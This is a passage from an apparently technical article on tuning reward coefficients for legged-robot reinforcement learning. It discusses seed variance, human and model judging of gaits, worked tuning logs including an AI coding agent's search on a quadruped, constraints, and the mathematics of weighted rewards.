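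The random seed can also make a reward look better than it is. In one long training run, Fu and colleagues measured 59.5% lower joint acceleration with a new reward than with the competing method. When they repeated the comparison from scratch with three seeds, the difference shrank to 7.2%, too small to distinguish from chance. The repeat also differed in how training started, so luck may not explain the entire change, but the single run greatly overstated the new reward's effect.

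Suppose a reward produces trembling with half of all seeds. An engineer sees trembling, changes a coefficient that has no effect on it, and retrains once with a new seed. Half the time the trembling will be gone, and the engineer will credit the change. If the engineer requires three new runs to all be smooth, an irrelevant change passes only one time in eight. Retraining the *old* reward with another seed is just as informative, and it shows whether the reward was at fault in the first place.

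### How well people judge rollouts

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of human judgement in which two of its authors rated 257 clips from 22 simulated tasks, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each clip. They used five-point scales to rate completion (how fully the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (how closely the way it did so matched what they expected). They skipped naturalness for one group of tasks. Each clip played in a loop, and they could pause it but not rewind it.

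The table compares the completion ratings with a numerical score for the same episode. A rank correlation of 1 means the raters and the score put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Both averages run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | What the robots do | Clips | Rank correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm opens drawers, presses buttons, moves objects | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
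| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | An arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the score because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose. They often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, they were harsher than the score because it rewarded upright forward motion that they could see wasn't walking. The HumanoidBench ratings were also so low overall that they left little room for ranking.

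The raters agreed more on completion (rank correlation 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). Both raters scored only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so these figures are rough. When a rater saw the same clip again without warning, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. If robot engineers are similarly inconsistent, some apparent progress towards a natural gait may be a shift in the engineer's own standard.

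Raters largely agreed about the worst gaits. Of 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as highly confident. Nine of the 67 learned policies received more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward that ships with the benchmark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two motions programmed by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, earned comparable reward. The reference reward can therefore be high for a strange gait, whether the gait is learned or programmed by hand.

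In another clip, a policy for scratching a patient's itch also exceeded 75% of its reference reward. At one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Ordinary video doesn't show contact force, so an engineer would find this fault only by plotting it.

The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. The rewards they judged were written by language models, not tuned by engineers on a walking robot. The HumanoidBench policies trained for one million steps, while Zhong and colleagues trained their robot for nearly eight billion. The policies also used FastTD3, the algorithm that gave Seo and colleagues abrupt arm movements with an otherwise good reward. Some of the flailing may come from this training setup. The study is better evidence that a high score can accompany an obviously bad gait than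 of how often this happens to a careful engineer.

The same paper also studies repeated tuning in which a language model both inspects the results and revises the reward. In a comparison of six published methods, extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The paper's explanation is that later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, which it illustrates with an example but doesn't support with a count of the edits. A separate test divided 16 candidate rewards among different numbers of rounds on ten manipulation tasks. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as writing them over several rounds with feedback. Several rounds with feedback worked better on the other three tasks, which were harder.

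The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the optimal behaviour. Over five rounds of revision on the ten manipulation tasks, the robot's score improved, but the average distance rose slightly for every method they measured. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not reliably produce better policies.

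### Vision-language models as viewers

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can review the video in place of an engineer. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which such a model splits an instruction into subtasks. The model then examines frames from each rollout together with the value of every reward term, describes what went wrong and rewrites the reward.

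In one example, a humanoid was instructed to walk up to a package and push it to a goal, but it moved the package by leaning its torso against it. The model identified the lean from the images and also cited weak hand-contact values of 0.14 and 0.25. It then changed the reward formula so that the package's forward motion counted only while both hands touched it. Adjusting the existing coefficients could not have reproduced this change exactly.

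On four humanoid tasks that involved handling objects, Lee and colleagues' system scored 0.70 for alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. Eureka, which revises rewards from numbers alone, scored 0.47 but completed the tasks slightly more often, with a success rate of 0.52 against 0.42. On two test tasks, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time. Adding the visual analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, by far the largest gain from any part.

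A second vision-language model, GPT-4.1, assigned those alignment scores, and no people checked them. The system's viewer was GPT-5, from the same company, so the two models may share blind spots. Lee and colleagues list imperfect fine-grained visual reasoning among the method's limits.

Smoothness appears to be one such blind spot. Fu and colleagues had four commercial models score the appearance of humanoid gaits in about 100 episodes each, then compared the scores with measured joint acceleration. All four scored jerkier clips higher, with an average correlation of 0.66 between score and acceleration. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models mistake large limb movements for confident walking. A still frame doesn't show acceleration, and the clips that their system sent for scoring during training had 12 frames covering 0.4 seconds, less than a full walking stride. An engineer who used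 these scores to choose between two smoothness coefficients would tend to pick the one that produced the jerkier gait.

A model may also judge less accurately near the end of tuning, when the policies are better. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, for both poor and good policies. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the human raters on poor policies, but its average error on high-scoring ones was about 0.42. The paper recommends giving a model judge the quantities that video doesn't show, such as the robot's velocity in a speed task.

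## The order of tuning, followed through two experiment logs

An engineer who finds several faults in a gait has to decide which one to fix first, and fixing one can bring back another. Papers seldom describe this process because they usually print only the final coefficients. But *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* includes a log of nine training runs, with the engineer's comment on each. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a longer search, with more than 70 experiments on one four-legged robot. Neither is a plain record of an engineer at work, because the researchers wrote up the nine runs to show the advantages of constraints, and a language model did most of the tuning in the longer search.

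### Nine runs to a trot

The short log starts from a tutorial for RaiSim, a physics simulator. The robot should move forward at more than 1 m/s with little torque, and the engineer also wants it to trot. The tutorial's reward has only two terms, speed with a coefficient of 0.3 and torque with a coefficient of 0.00004.

After each run the engineer checks four numbers. The velocity reward measures how well the robot maintains its speed. Body contact is the share of time steps in which the robot touches the ground, or itself, with anything but its feet. Slip is the average horizontal speed of the points in contact with the ground. Gait mismatch is the share of feet that are on the ground when the target trot has them in the air, or vice versa.

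| Run | Coefficient changed | Velocity reward | Body contact | Slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch | Engineer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (speed and torque only) | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 | Too much body contact and slip, wrong gait |
| 1 | Body contact: 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Still too much body contact |
| 2 | Body contact: 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 | Body contact still frequent |
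| 3 | Body contact: 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 | Almost no body contact; turn to slip |
| 4 | Slip: 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 | Still too much slip |
| 5 | Slip: 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 | Slip still frequent |
| 6 | Slip: 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Slip acceptable, but the task suffers |
| 7 | Slip: 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 | Slip acceptable; turn to the gait |
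| 8 | Gait: 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Does not follow the trot |
| 9 | Gait: 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Gait acceptable, slightly more slip |

With only speed and torque in the reward, the robot moves fast enough, but some part other than a foot is touching something about a third of the time. Its contact points skid at 1.10 m/s, roughly the robot's target speed, which suggests that it slides more than it walks.

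The engineer deals with body contact first. A coefficient of 1 lowers it from 0.32 to 0.21, and 100 lowers it to 0.02. The engineer still finds that too frequent and raises the coefficient to 10,000, which removes nearly all of it. Slip, which the reward doesn't penalize yet, doubles to 2.10 m/s in run 2 and falls back to 1.23 m/s in run 3. The robot may have found a different way to keep its body off the ground, or the difference may come from the seed, but one result per setting isn't enough to tell which.

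The engineer tunes the slip coefficient next. A coefficient of 1 has no visible effect, and 100 reduces slip to 0.17 m/s. At 10,000, slip falls to 0.05 m/s, but the velocity reward, which stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 in every earlier run, drops from 0.96 to 0.78. The engineer then lowers the coefficient to 1,000, the only time they reduce one, and the velocity reward recovers to 0.92 with slip at 0.09 m/s. Each tenfold increase from 100 to 10,000 nearly halves the slip, but the first lowers the velocity reward by 0.04 and the second by 0.14.

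The gait mismatch stays near 0.5 for eight runs. The target trot has each foot on the ground half of the time, so any pattern of steps unrelated to the target's rhythm gives a mismatch of about 0.5, even a neat trot at a slightly different tempo. The engineer therefore can't tell from the mismatch whether run 8, with a gait coefficient of 100, came close. At a coefficient of 10,000, the mismatch falls to 0.03 and the velocity reward drops from 0.91 to 0.87. The engineer's last comment notes a slight increase in slip, but the new gait may not be the cause, because slip had already risen from 0.09 to 0.12 in run 8, when the robot wasn't yet following the trot.

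Every increase in the log multiplies a coefficient by 100, and the one decrease divides a coefficient by 10. The body-contact coefficient moves by a factor of 10,000. Small adjustments would have been useless at this stage because the engineer didn't know the right order of magnitude for any of the three terms.

The absolute sizes are harder to interpret. If the slip penalty were 1,000 times the slip in metres per second, the robot in run 7 would lose 90 per step and earn less than 1 for its speed, so standing still would score far better than walking. Since the robot walks, the code presumably scales the penalties by some factor that isn't in the log.

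### The same trot with three limits

The researchers then reach the same goal with constraints. The algorithm still maximizes the reward for speed and torque, but for each constraint it adds a barrier to the objective:

log(d − J) / t

J is the discounted sum of the constrained quantity over the episode, d is the limit on that sum, and t sets how abruptly the barrier acts. The barrier is nearly flat when J is well inside the limit, so it hardly affects training there, but it falls steeply as J nears the limit. An untrained robot breaks most limits at once, and each broken limit would require the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. The algorithm therefore uses a temporary limit just above the robot's current value and tightens it as the robot improves.

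| Run | Limit added | Velocity reward | Body contact | Slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body contact at most 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Slip at most 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Gait mismatch at most 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

The order is the same, and each limit works at the first attempt. The final policy is faster than the one from run 9, slips less, and stays closer to the trot.

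The comparison of three runs with nine deserves some suspicion, because the researchers designed the scenario to make this point. The engineer in the nine-run log starts with coefficients of 1 for both body contact and slip, and ends with 10,000 and 1,000. Someone who had used these terms in this simulator before could have started near the final values and might also have finished in three runs. The two logs also apply different standards. In run 2 of the nine, the engineer rejects a body contact of 0.02 as too frequent, but the constraint in the three-run log allows 0.025. The final policy in the nine-run log has a slip of 0.12 m/s, which would break the three-run log's limit of 0.1 m/s.

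The comparison does support the narrower claim that an engineer can choose a slip limit of 0.1 m/s before the first run by thinking about feet and floors, whereas nobody could have guessed the 1,000. Choosing limits takes some experience too, and in their main experiments the researchers set the slip limit after looking at training logs. A limit also protects earlier work. Adding the gait constraint raised slip from 0.05 to 0.09, which was still within the limit. In a separate test on the four-legged Raibo, the researchers doubled the torque coefficient in one run and the smoothness coefficient in another, and the robot still respected every limit.

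In the talk *Deployment Ready RL*, Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, advises engineers to enforce everything with soft constraints rather than hard limits, because hard limits will hurt training. The robots here learned anyway, possibly because the temporary limits are very loose at the start of training.

### Fourteen waves on the DHAV1 robot

DHAV1 is a four-legged robot with twelve driven joints. Khandelwal and Gupta had Claude, Anthropic's language model, tune its walking on rough ground in Isaac Lab. Claude worked as an agent in a coding tool that let it edit files and start training runs. A person gave it short directions, such as to consult openly available code for walking on rough terrain. Claude read the logs, chose the changes, ran several experiments at a time on four graphics cards and stopped runs that had hung. It worked in fourteen waves, planning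 each one from the results so far.

The agent judged progress mainly from numbers: the total reward and its breakdown by term, the speed error, the difficulty of terrain the robot reached, and the share of episodes that ended without a fall. These numbers can show when a robot is standing still. Under HIM, one of the two learning methods the agent tried, the robot survived most episodes but never advanced to harder terrain, and its speed error stayed above 1.4. With the same reward, the standard method PPO brought the error below 0.3. But the agent would have missed a limp or a stiffly held leg unless the fault changed one of the logged numbers.

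The first wave failed because the penalties on posture and rough movement cancelled most of the tracking reward. The agent softened them, for example by changing the coefficient for a tilted body from −5 to −1. The robot then explored more, but many runs froze partway through. In wave 6, the agent traced the freezing to the simulator, which tended to hang on terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes. On smoother terrain, runs finished and the agent could see the effect of a coefficient.

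In wave 7 the agent copied four terms from another project's code, including a reward for moving diagonal legs together and a penalty on uneven air times. It also tried much harsher penalties, and training collapsed. In experiment 033 the total reward was −0.85, and every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a robot with a negative total reward gains by falling early, but doesn't prove it, because a robot that never learned to stand would produce the same log.

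The agent went back to moderate penalties and then strengthened the gait and tracking terms. The table shows the main results from that point on. One of the two tracking coefficients is for speed and the other is for turning.

| Experiment | Main settings | Total reward | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 033 | Height −10, tilt −10, contact force −0.1 | −0.85 | (falls at once) |
| 035 | Moderate penalties | 65.6 | (not given) |
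| 039 | Tracking 5.0 and 2.5, stronger gait term | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 043 | Tracking 7.0 and 3.5, gait 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 052 | As 043, but gait 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| 053 | As 043, but height −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| 058 | Gait 0.5, height −10 and tilt −10 together | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 063 | As 058, with uneven air time at −6 instead of −4 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 066 | As 063, but tracking 8.0 and 4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
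| 071 | As 063, but gait 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |

The best run reuses two of the three harsh settings from the collapsed run, −10 for height and −10 for tilt. Khandelwal and Gupta list both among the aggressive penalties that produced dead policies, but later credit both with better tracking. So these two penalties did not cause the collapse by themselves, and the cause must lie in something else that differed between the runs.

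The contact-force penalty is one possible cause of the collapse. In experiment 063 it subtracted about 0.4 from the reward, apparently with a coefficient of −0.01, while the two tracking terms added about 8.7. At the collapsed run's coefficient of −0.1, the same contacts would have subtracted about 4, nearly half of what a fully trained robot receives for tracking. An untrained robot receives much less for tracking and probably hits the ground harder. A run with only the contact-force coefficient changed would have shown whether this penalty was the cause, but the paper reports none.

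From wave 10 on, the agent mostly changed one thing at a time, then combined the changes that seemed to help. It halved the gait coefficient in experiment 052 and strengthened the height penalty in 053. Experiment 058 combined both with a stronger tilt penalty and had an error of 0.266. A stronger penalty on uneven air times brought the error to 0.263, the lowest of the search, and the last two waves did not improve on it.

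Experiment 066 shows why the agent had to follow the speed error and not the total reward. The agent raised the tracking coefficients by a seventh, from 7.0 and 3.5 to 8.0 and 4.0. The total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the speed error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. Tracking makes up most of the total, so the larger coefficients alone would have raised the score of an unchanged policy to roughly 175.

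For the same reason, the roughly sixteenfold increase in total reward between the first wave and experiment 039 does not measure improvement in walking. The coefficients and terrain had changed, and the early figure comes from HIM and the later one from PPO.

Khandelwal and Gupta write that the agent searched the settings thoroughly. It tried seven values for the gait coefficient, four for the height and tilt penalties, three for tracking, six for air time and two for contact force. Even with height and tilt always changed together, those values allow 1,008 combinations, and the project ran fewer than 80 experiments. One-at-a-time changes test settings close to one good setting. They can miss a better one that requires changing two coefficients together, which is a real possibility when the terms affect each other.

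### Whether the last gains exceed the noise

The late improvements are small. Between experiments 058 and 063, the speed error fell by 0.003, or about 1%. From 052 to 063, over three changes of coefficients, it fell by 0.008.

The printed figures also make the steps look less orderly. Khandelwal and Gupta describe each step of the sequence 0.29, 0.27, 0.271, 0.266, 0.263 as a genuine improvement, but 0.271 is not visibly better than 0.27. Experiment 053's 0.275 is not better either, so neither change clearly helped on its own before the agent combined them. Longer training could also explain the drop from 0.29 to 0.27, because experiment 039's figure comes from update 991 and experiment 043 trained for 2,000 updates. Elsewhere in the paper, runs with the stronger tracking coefficients settle at an error of about 0.32, worse than the 0.29 of runs with the weaker ones.

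We can't tell whether 0.003 is meaningful without knowing how much the error varies when only the seed changes. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best result came out the same five times, on three different graphics cards. The two replays they name match experiment 063's error of 0.263 to the last printed digit, and the printed reward of experiment 072 is again 153.4. Such exact agreement suggests that the runs used the same seed. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, the simulator gives identical results for robots of this kind when the seed, hardware and software version are the same, and its standard scripts take the seed from a settings file. Unless somebody edited that file, the replays repeated the same computation. They show that the result wasn't a glitch, but they give no information about other seeds, which the paper doesn't mention.

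Other work gives a rough idea of how large the variation might be. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a simulated human, not a robot, to run as far as possible in ten seconds. Five runs with the same reward but different seeds covered 98 to 101 metres, a spread of about 3%. That percentage doesn't carry over directly to speed error, which is a different measure from distance, but it makes a 1% gain from a single run hardly convincing. With three seeds, Fu and colleagues could not distinguish a 7.2% difference from chance.

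The simulated sprinters' legs moved in much the same way with every seed, and most of the variation was in the arms. According to the paper, this may be because the arms contribute less to the reward. If this also holds for robots, seeds differ most in the aspects of movement that engineers adjust last, with small style and penalty terms.

Picking the best of many runs adds to the problem. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the seed alone makes the error vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 (an invented figure). The best of ten runs would then be about 0.008 below the average, which is as large as the whole gain from experiment 052 to 063. Training the settings from both experiments with five new seeds each would show whether any of that gain is real. Elle Miller recommends using at least five seeds and judging a change by the mean over seeds, not by the best run.

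The 0.282 in experiment 066 also comes from one run, so it is weak evidence that stronger tracking coefficients make tracking worse. The total reward rose because of scale, which follows from arithmetic and needs no more seeds to confirm.

### Task, safety, style, fine adjustment

Both searches got the robot moving before improving how it moved. In the nine-run log, the engineer then removed behaviors that could damage a robot, chose the gait, and accepted small losses elsewhere. The order is roughly task, safety, style, and then fine adjustment.

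There are strong reasons to tune the task reward before the penalties. A robot that does nothing already satisfies most penalties, so their values mean little until it walks. Harsh penalties can also prevent the robot from learning the task, as they seem to have done in the first wave and in experiment 033. For manipulation, Miller similarly advises checking that the arm can reach a point before training it to juggle. Miller once penalized a robot hand by 10 for dropping a ball and later concluded that this can impede learning, since the hand already loses all its future reward when the episode ends.

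There is less evidence for tuning safety before style. The engineer in the nine-run log used that order but never tried another. On DHAV1, the agent added gait terms in wave 7 and raised the height and tilt penalties in waves 10 and 11, so it tuned style before some of the terms that keep the robot upright. Safety and style also overlap, since a slipping foot wears out hardware and looks bad. A practical reason to remove body contact early is that a robot sliding on its belly has no gait to adjust.

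Fine adjustment makes sense only at the end, because every earlier change can shift the best values of the coefficients already set. The benefit of keeping a record of earlier rounds has been measured only for automated systems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for language models that write rewards, in simulation and mostly on tasks other than walking. Only four clearly helped, and one of them was giving the model a history of four turns.

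Some engineers leave much of the ordering to a single training run. Morgenstein describes the size of a coefficient as a loose code for the order in which the robot learns. The learning algorithm has a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward, and the policy learns from the difference between that prediction and what happens. Large task rewards cause the largest surprises, so the robot learns the task first. Once the critic predicts those rewards well, the small penalties account for more of the remaining surprise, and the motion gradually becomes smoother. (Schedules that phase in the penalties impose a similar order explicitly.)

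Morgenstein therefore trains for two to five times longer than the reward curve seems to require, usually 20,000 to 30,000 updates with about 4,000 simulated robots. The DHAV1 runs stopped at 2,000 updates and used at most about 4,000 robots. If Morgenstein is right, the agent was adjusting small penalties before they had taken full effect, and some of its late comparisons may reflect how fast a policy improves more than how well it eventually performs.

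### Starting from a borrowed table

Many engineers copy a complete reward table and start with the fine adjustment instead of building a reward up from two terms. *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains humanoids to walk on narrow beams and scattered footholds, takes most of its reward table from five earlier papers. The table has the usual walking terms plus a separate group for placing the feet.

Some coefficients recur across papers. *BeamDojo* penalizes squared vertical velocity with a coefficient of 2.0 and squared roll and pitch speeds with 0.05. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) lists the same two values for a large set of computer-generated robots, and Wang and colleagues also use 2.0 for vertical velocity. Independent tuning is very unlikely to produce such agreement, so these coefficients probably come from a common source.

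Whether a borrowed table works depends on how much the terms change in size from robot to robot. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, the researchers tuned a twelve-term reward at length for Raibo, then used it for Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently built legs. They changed only the torque coefficient, which they adjusted automatically for mass. Anymal C followed commands poorly and held its hips far from their normal angles. The reward included a penalty for such hip angles, but it was too small on the new robot to matter.

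*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* had more success, with one table that worked for every robot in its set. It averages the joint terms over the joints and the foot terms over the feet, so a robot with more legs doesn't automatically incur larger penalties. The researchers still changed four coefficients to improve the humanoids' gait, including raising speed tracking from 2.0 to 3.0 and turning from 1.0 to 1.5. An engineer who borrows a table that suits the robot can therefore skip to the style stage.

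Rules for converting coefficients between robots help only partly. In the constraint-based method, the researchers divide the torque coefficient by the robot's mass relative to Raibo's, then correct the result by hand after watching the motion. These corrections range from a factor of 0.2 for the humanoid Atlas to 6 for the small Mini-cheetah, a thirtyfold difference that the mass rule doesn't account for. The researchers could leave the other two reward coefficients unchanged on all seven robots.

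Engineers also reuse their own rewards. Morgenstein uses a favourite set everywhere, but stresses that it came from trial and error and that finding the right values takes practice on each robot. A borrowed table saves the early rounds of tuning because somebody else already did them, but usually no log of those rounds was published, so the new user doesn't know which numbers matter.

### Starting with very few terms

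*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It trains two humanoids with fewer than ten reward terms, while comparable rewards often have more than twenty. Seo and colleagues add a term only if the robot clearly needs it. The terms reward following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting the feet to a set height and staying up, and they penalize extreme joint positions, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt commands.

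With so few terms, an engineer can test many settings quickly, and a change in the gait has fewer possible causes. Seo and colleagues use nearly the same reward for both robots and three learning algorithms, which suggests that this reward depends less on exact coefficients than longer rewards do. But they don't compare it directly with a longer reward tuned with equal care. They also say they aren't trying to enforce a particular style, so an engineer who wants a specific gait may end up adding the missing terms.

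The short reward also relies on other parts of the training setup. Seo and colleagues end an episode as soon as the torso or any other part besides the feet touches the ground, which serves much of the same purpose as the body-contact penalty in the nine-run log. They also mirror the training data from left to right, so the robot tends towards a symmetrical walk without a symmetry term in the reward. This lets them make some of the decisions that others express as coefficients without having to weigh them against the speed reward.

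### Continuing from the previous policy

In all the approaches so far, changing the reward means training a new policy from scratch, and any fault the engineer has already fixed can return. The engineer can instead keep the trained policy and change only what is wrong with it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists this as a standard option for automated systems. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* does this in its second stage, which adds the penalty on joint motion during standing.

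Continuing training with a new reward can make a robot lose a skill it has already learned. Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) report an example in *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*. They had trained Cassie, a two-legged robot about a metre tall, to step in place by imitating recorded motions, but its pelvis shook, which would wear out the hardware. They wrote a new reward with two equally weighted terms, one for a steady pelvis and one for matching the commanded speed, and continued training at a commanded speed of zero. Cassie learned to stand still, which satisfied the new reward because neither term required stepping.

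Xie and colleagues solved the problem by making the old policy part of the new objective. They let the old policy walk in simulation with random noise added to its commands, so that it kept getting slightly off balance. At each moment they recorded the robot's state and the command that the policy would have given without noise. The recordings therefore contain examples of how to recover as well as how to walk. The new policy then starts from scratch and maximizes

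J_new − w · D

where J_new is the return under the new reward, D is the average squared difference between the new policy's commands and the recorded ones, and w sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one. In each update, 3,000 recorded examples pull towards the old behaviour and 3,000 fresh steps pull towards the new reward. With the same pelvis reward that had made it stand still, Cassie now kept stepping, and its pelvis was much steadier.

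Each later round could then address one fault. Xie and colleagues next rewarded only low joint accelerations, and the real robot put its feet down more softly and quietly. In another round they penalized foot lifts below 20 centimetres, and the lifts rose from 10 centimetres to as much as 20 while the robot still walked well. The order again runs from the task to wear on the hardware and then to style, but the engineer never has to weigh ten terms against each other, because the recordings specify everything that should stay the same.

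The method adds its own coefficient, w, and also carries over the old policy's faults unless the new reward addresses them. After three or four rounds, no single reward describes how Cassie walks. The last reward covers only joint acceleration or foot height, and the rest of the gait comes from a chain of earlier policies that goes back to the recorded motions. Someone who wanted the same walk on another robot would have to repeat the sequence in order.

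## How coefficients interact

All the terms in a reward act on the same policy, so changing one coefficient can affect every quantity the reward measures. Some of these side effects follow from the weighted sum itself, and others come from imperfect training. To tell them apart, it helps to start with an ideal learner that always finds the policy with the highest expected return.

### What holds for an ideal learner

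Let Jᵢ be the expected return of term i alone, before the engineer multiplies it by its coefficient wᵢ. Penalties count as negative numbers here, so every coefficient is positive and a higher Jᵢ is always better. The ideal learner reaches

J*(w) = max over all policies of (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ)

For any single policy, J₁ to Jₙ are fixed numbers, so plotting its total against one coefficient wᵢ gives a straight line with slope Jᵢ. Each policy has its own line, and the learner picks the policy whose line is highest at the current coefficient. J* is the upper edge of these lines. Such an edge can only bend upwards, so J* is convex. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this surface for problems with several rewards, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is convex and made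 of flat pieces. Wherever J* has a slope with respect to wᵢ, that slope is the Jᵢ of the best policy.

Raising a coefficient never lowers the best policy's return on that term. Suppose policy A is best at first, and policy B is best after the engineer raises wᵢ by d. The increase adds d·Jᵢ(A) to A's total and d·Jᵢ(B) to B's. A's total was at least as high as B's before the increase, so B must gain at least as much as A to be best afterward. Jᵢ(B) therefore can't be lower than Jᵢ(A). *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2024) proves this for any set of candidates. The proof doesn't require returns to change smoothly between policies, so it also covers robots that switch abruptly between gaits.

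By the same comparison, if raising wᵢ improves Jᵢ by some amount, the weighted sum of all the other terms falls by at least the old wᵢ times that amount and at most the new wᵢ times that amount. A coefficient is therefore an exchange rate between its term and the rest of the reward. These bounds apply only to the sum, so they don't determine which of the other terms will fall, and some may even improve.

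Side effects are also symmetric. The effect of wⱼ on Jᵢ equals the effect of wᵢ on Jⱼ because both are the same second derivative of J*. If raising the torque coefficient makes the robot track its commanded speed less well, raising the tracking coefficient will make it use more torque. The effects are equal per unit of coefficient, which is seldom a convenient measure when one coefficient is 1.5 and the other is 0.00001. Where the best policy jumps from one gait to another, the derivatives don't exist, but the two effects still have the same sign.

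Multiplying all coefficients by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's total reward by that number and so keeps their ranking the same. Klemenc and Scagliotti prove this in one line in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) and therefore work only with coefficients that add up to 1. The humanoid with 21 reward terms thus has 20 ratios to tune, though there are still 210 pairs of terms that may affect each other.

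### Why tuned coefficients go stale

Consider a robot that chooses only its speed v, in metres per second, when the engineer has commanded 1 m/s. Its reward is

−w₁(v − 1)² − w₂v² − w₃v²

The first term is for tracking. The other two could be penalties on torque and joint speed, which both grow as the robot goes faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed:

v = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

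| w₁ (tracking) | w₂ (first penalty) | w₃ (second penalty) | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Suppose the engineer has tuned w₂ to 0.1 and is satisfied with a speed of 0.91 m/s. Adding the second penalty at 0.1 slows the robot to 0.83 m/s. w₂ is now too strong, although neither it nor the robot has changed. The engineer can restore the original speed by removing the first penalty or doubling the tracking coefficient. With ten such penalties at 0.1 each, the robot would walk at 0.5 m/s, even though each penalty alone would reduce its speed by less than a tenth.

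The effects are symmetric here too. Starting from the coefficients in the first row, raising w₂ by 0.01 lowers the tracking return by about 0.0015, and raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the first penalty's return by about the same amount.

An old coefficient needs retuning after a new term is added only if both terms depend on the same part of the motion. If the new term were −w₃(h − 0.1)², where h is a foot height that the robot could choose independently of its speed, the best speed would remain 0.91 m/s. On a real robot, few terms are that independent, because the same dozen or so joints produce the speed, foot height, torque and posture. When Zhong and colleagues gave their robot an arm to control, they changed three coefficients they had already set for walking.

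In this toy case the two penalties are identical, so one correction to w₁ restores the old behaviour exactly. In a real reward, the new term usually penalizes a different mix of movements than the old one. Doubling the tracking coefficient might restore the speed but leave the robot with stiffer knees or shorter steps than before. The engineer then has to revisit several coefficients, and correcting one can change which values work for the others.

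### Jumps from one gait to another

In the toy case the best speed changes gradually with the coefficients, but when a robot chooses between distinct gaits, the best gait can change suddenly, even with an ideal learner. Park and colleagues give a small non-robot example with three actions and two kinds of reward. The first action earns 3 units of one kind per step, the second earns 3 units of the other kind, and the third earns 1 unit of each.

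If the two coefficients add up to 1, the first action is best when w₁ is above 0.5, and the second is best when w₁ is below 0.5. Lowering w₁ from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't change which action is best, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the best action from the first to the second. The third action is never best, because it always earns 1 in total and the better of the other two earns at least 1.5. If the actions were gaits, an engineer who wanted the third one couldn't get it with any pair of coefficients.

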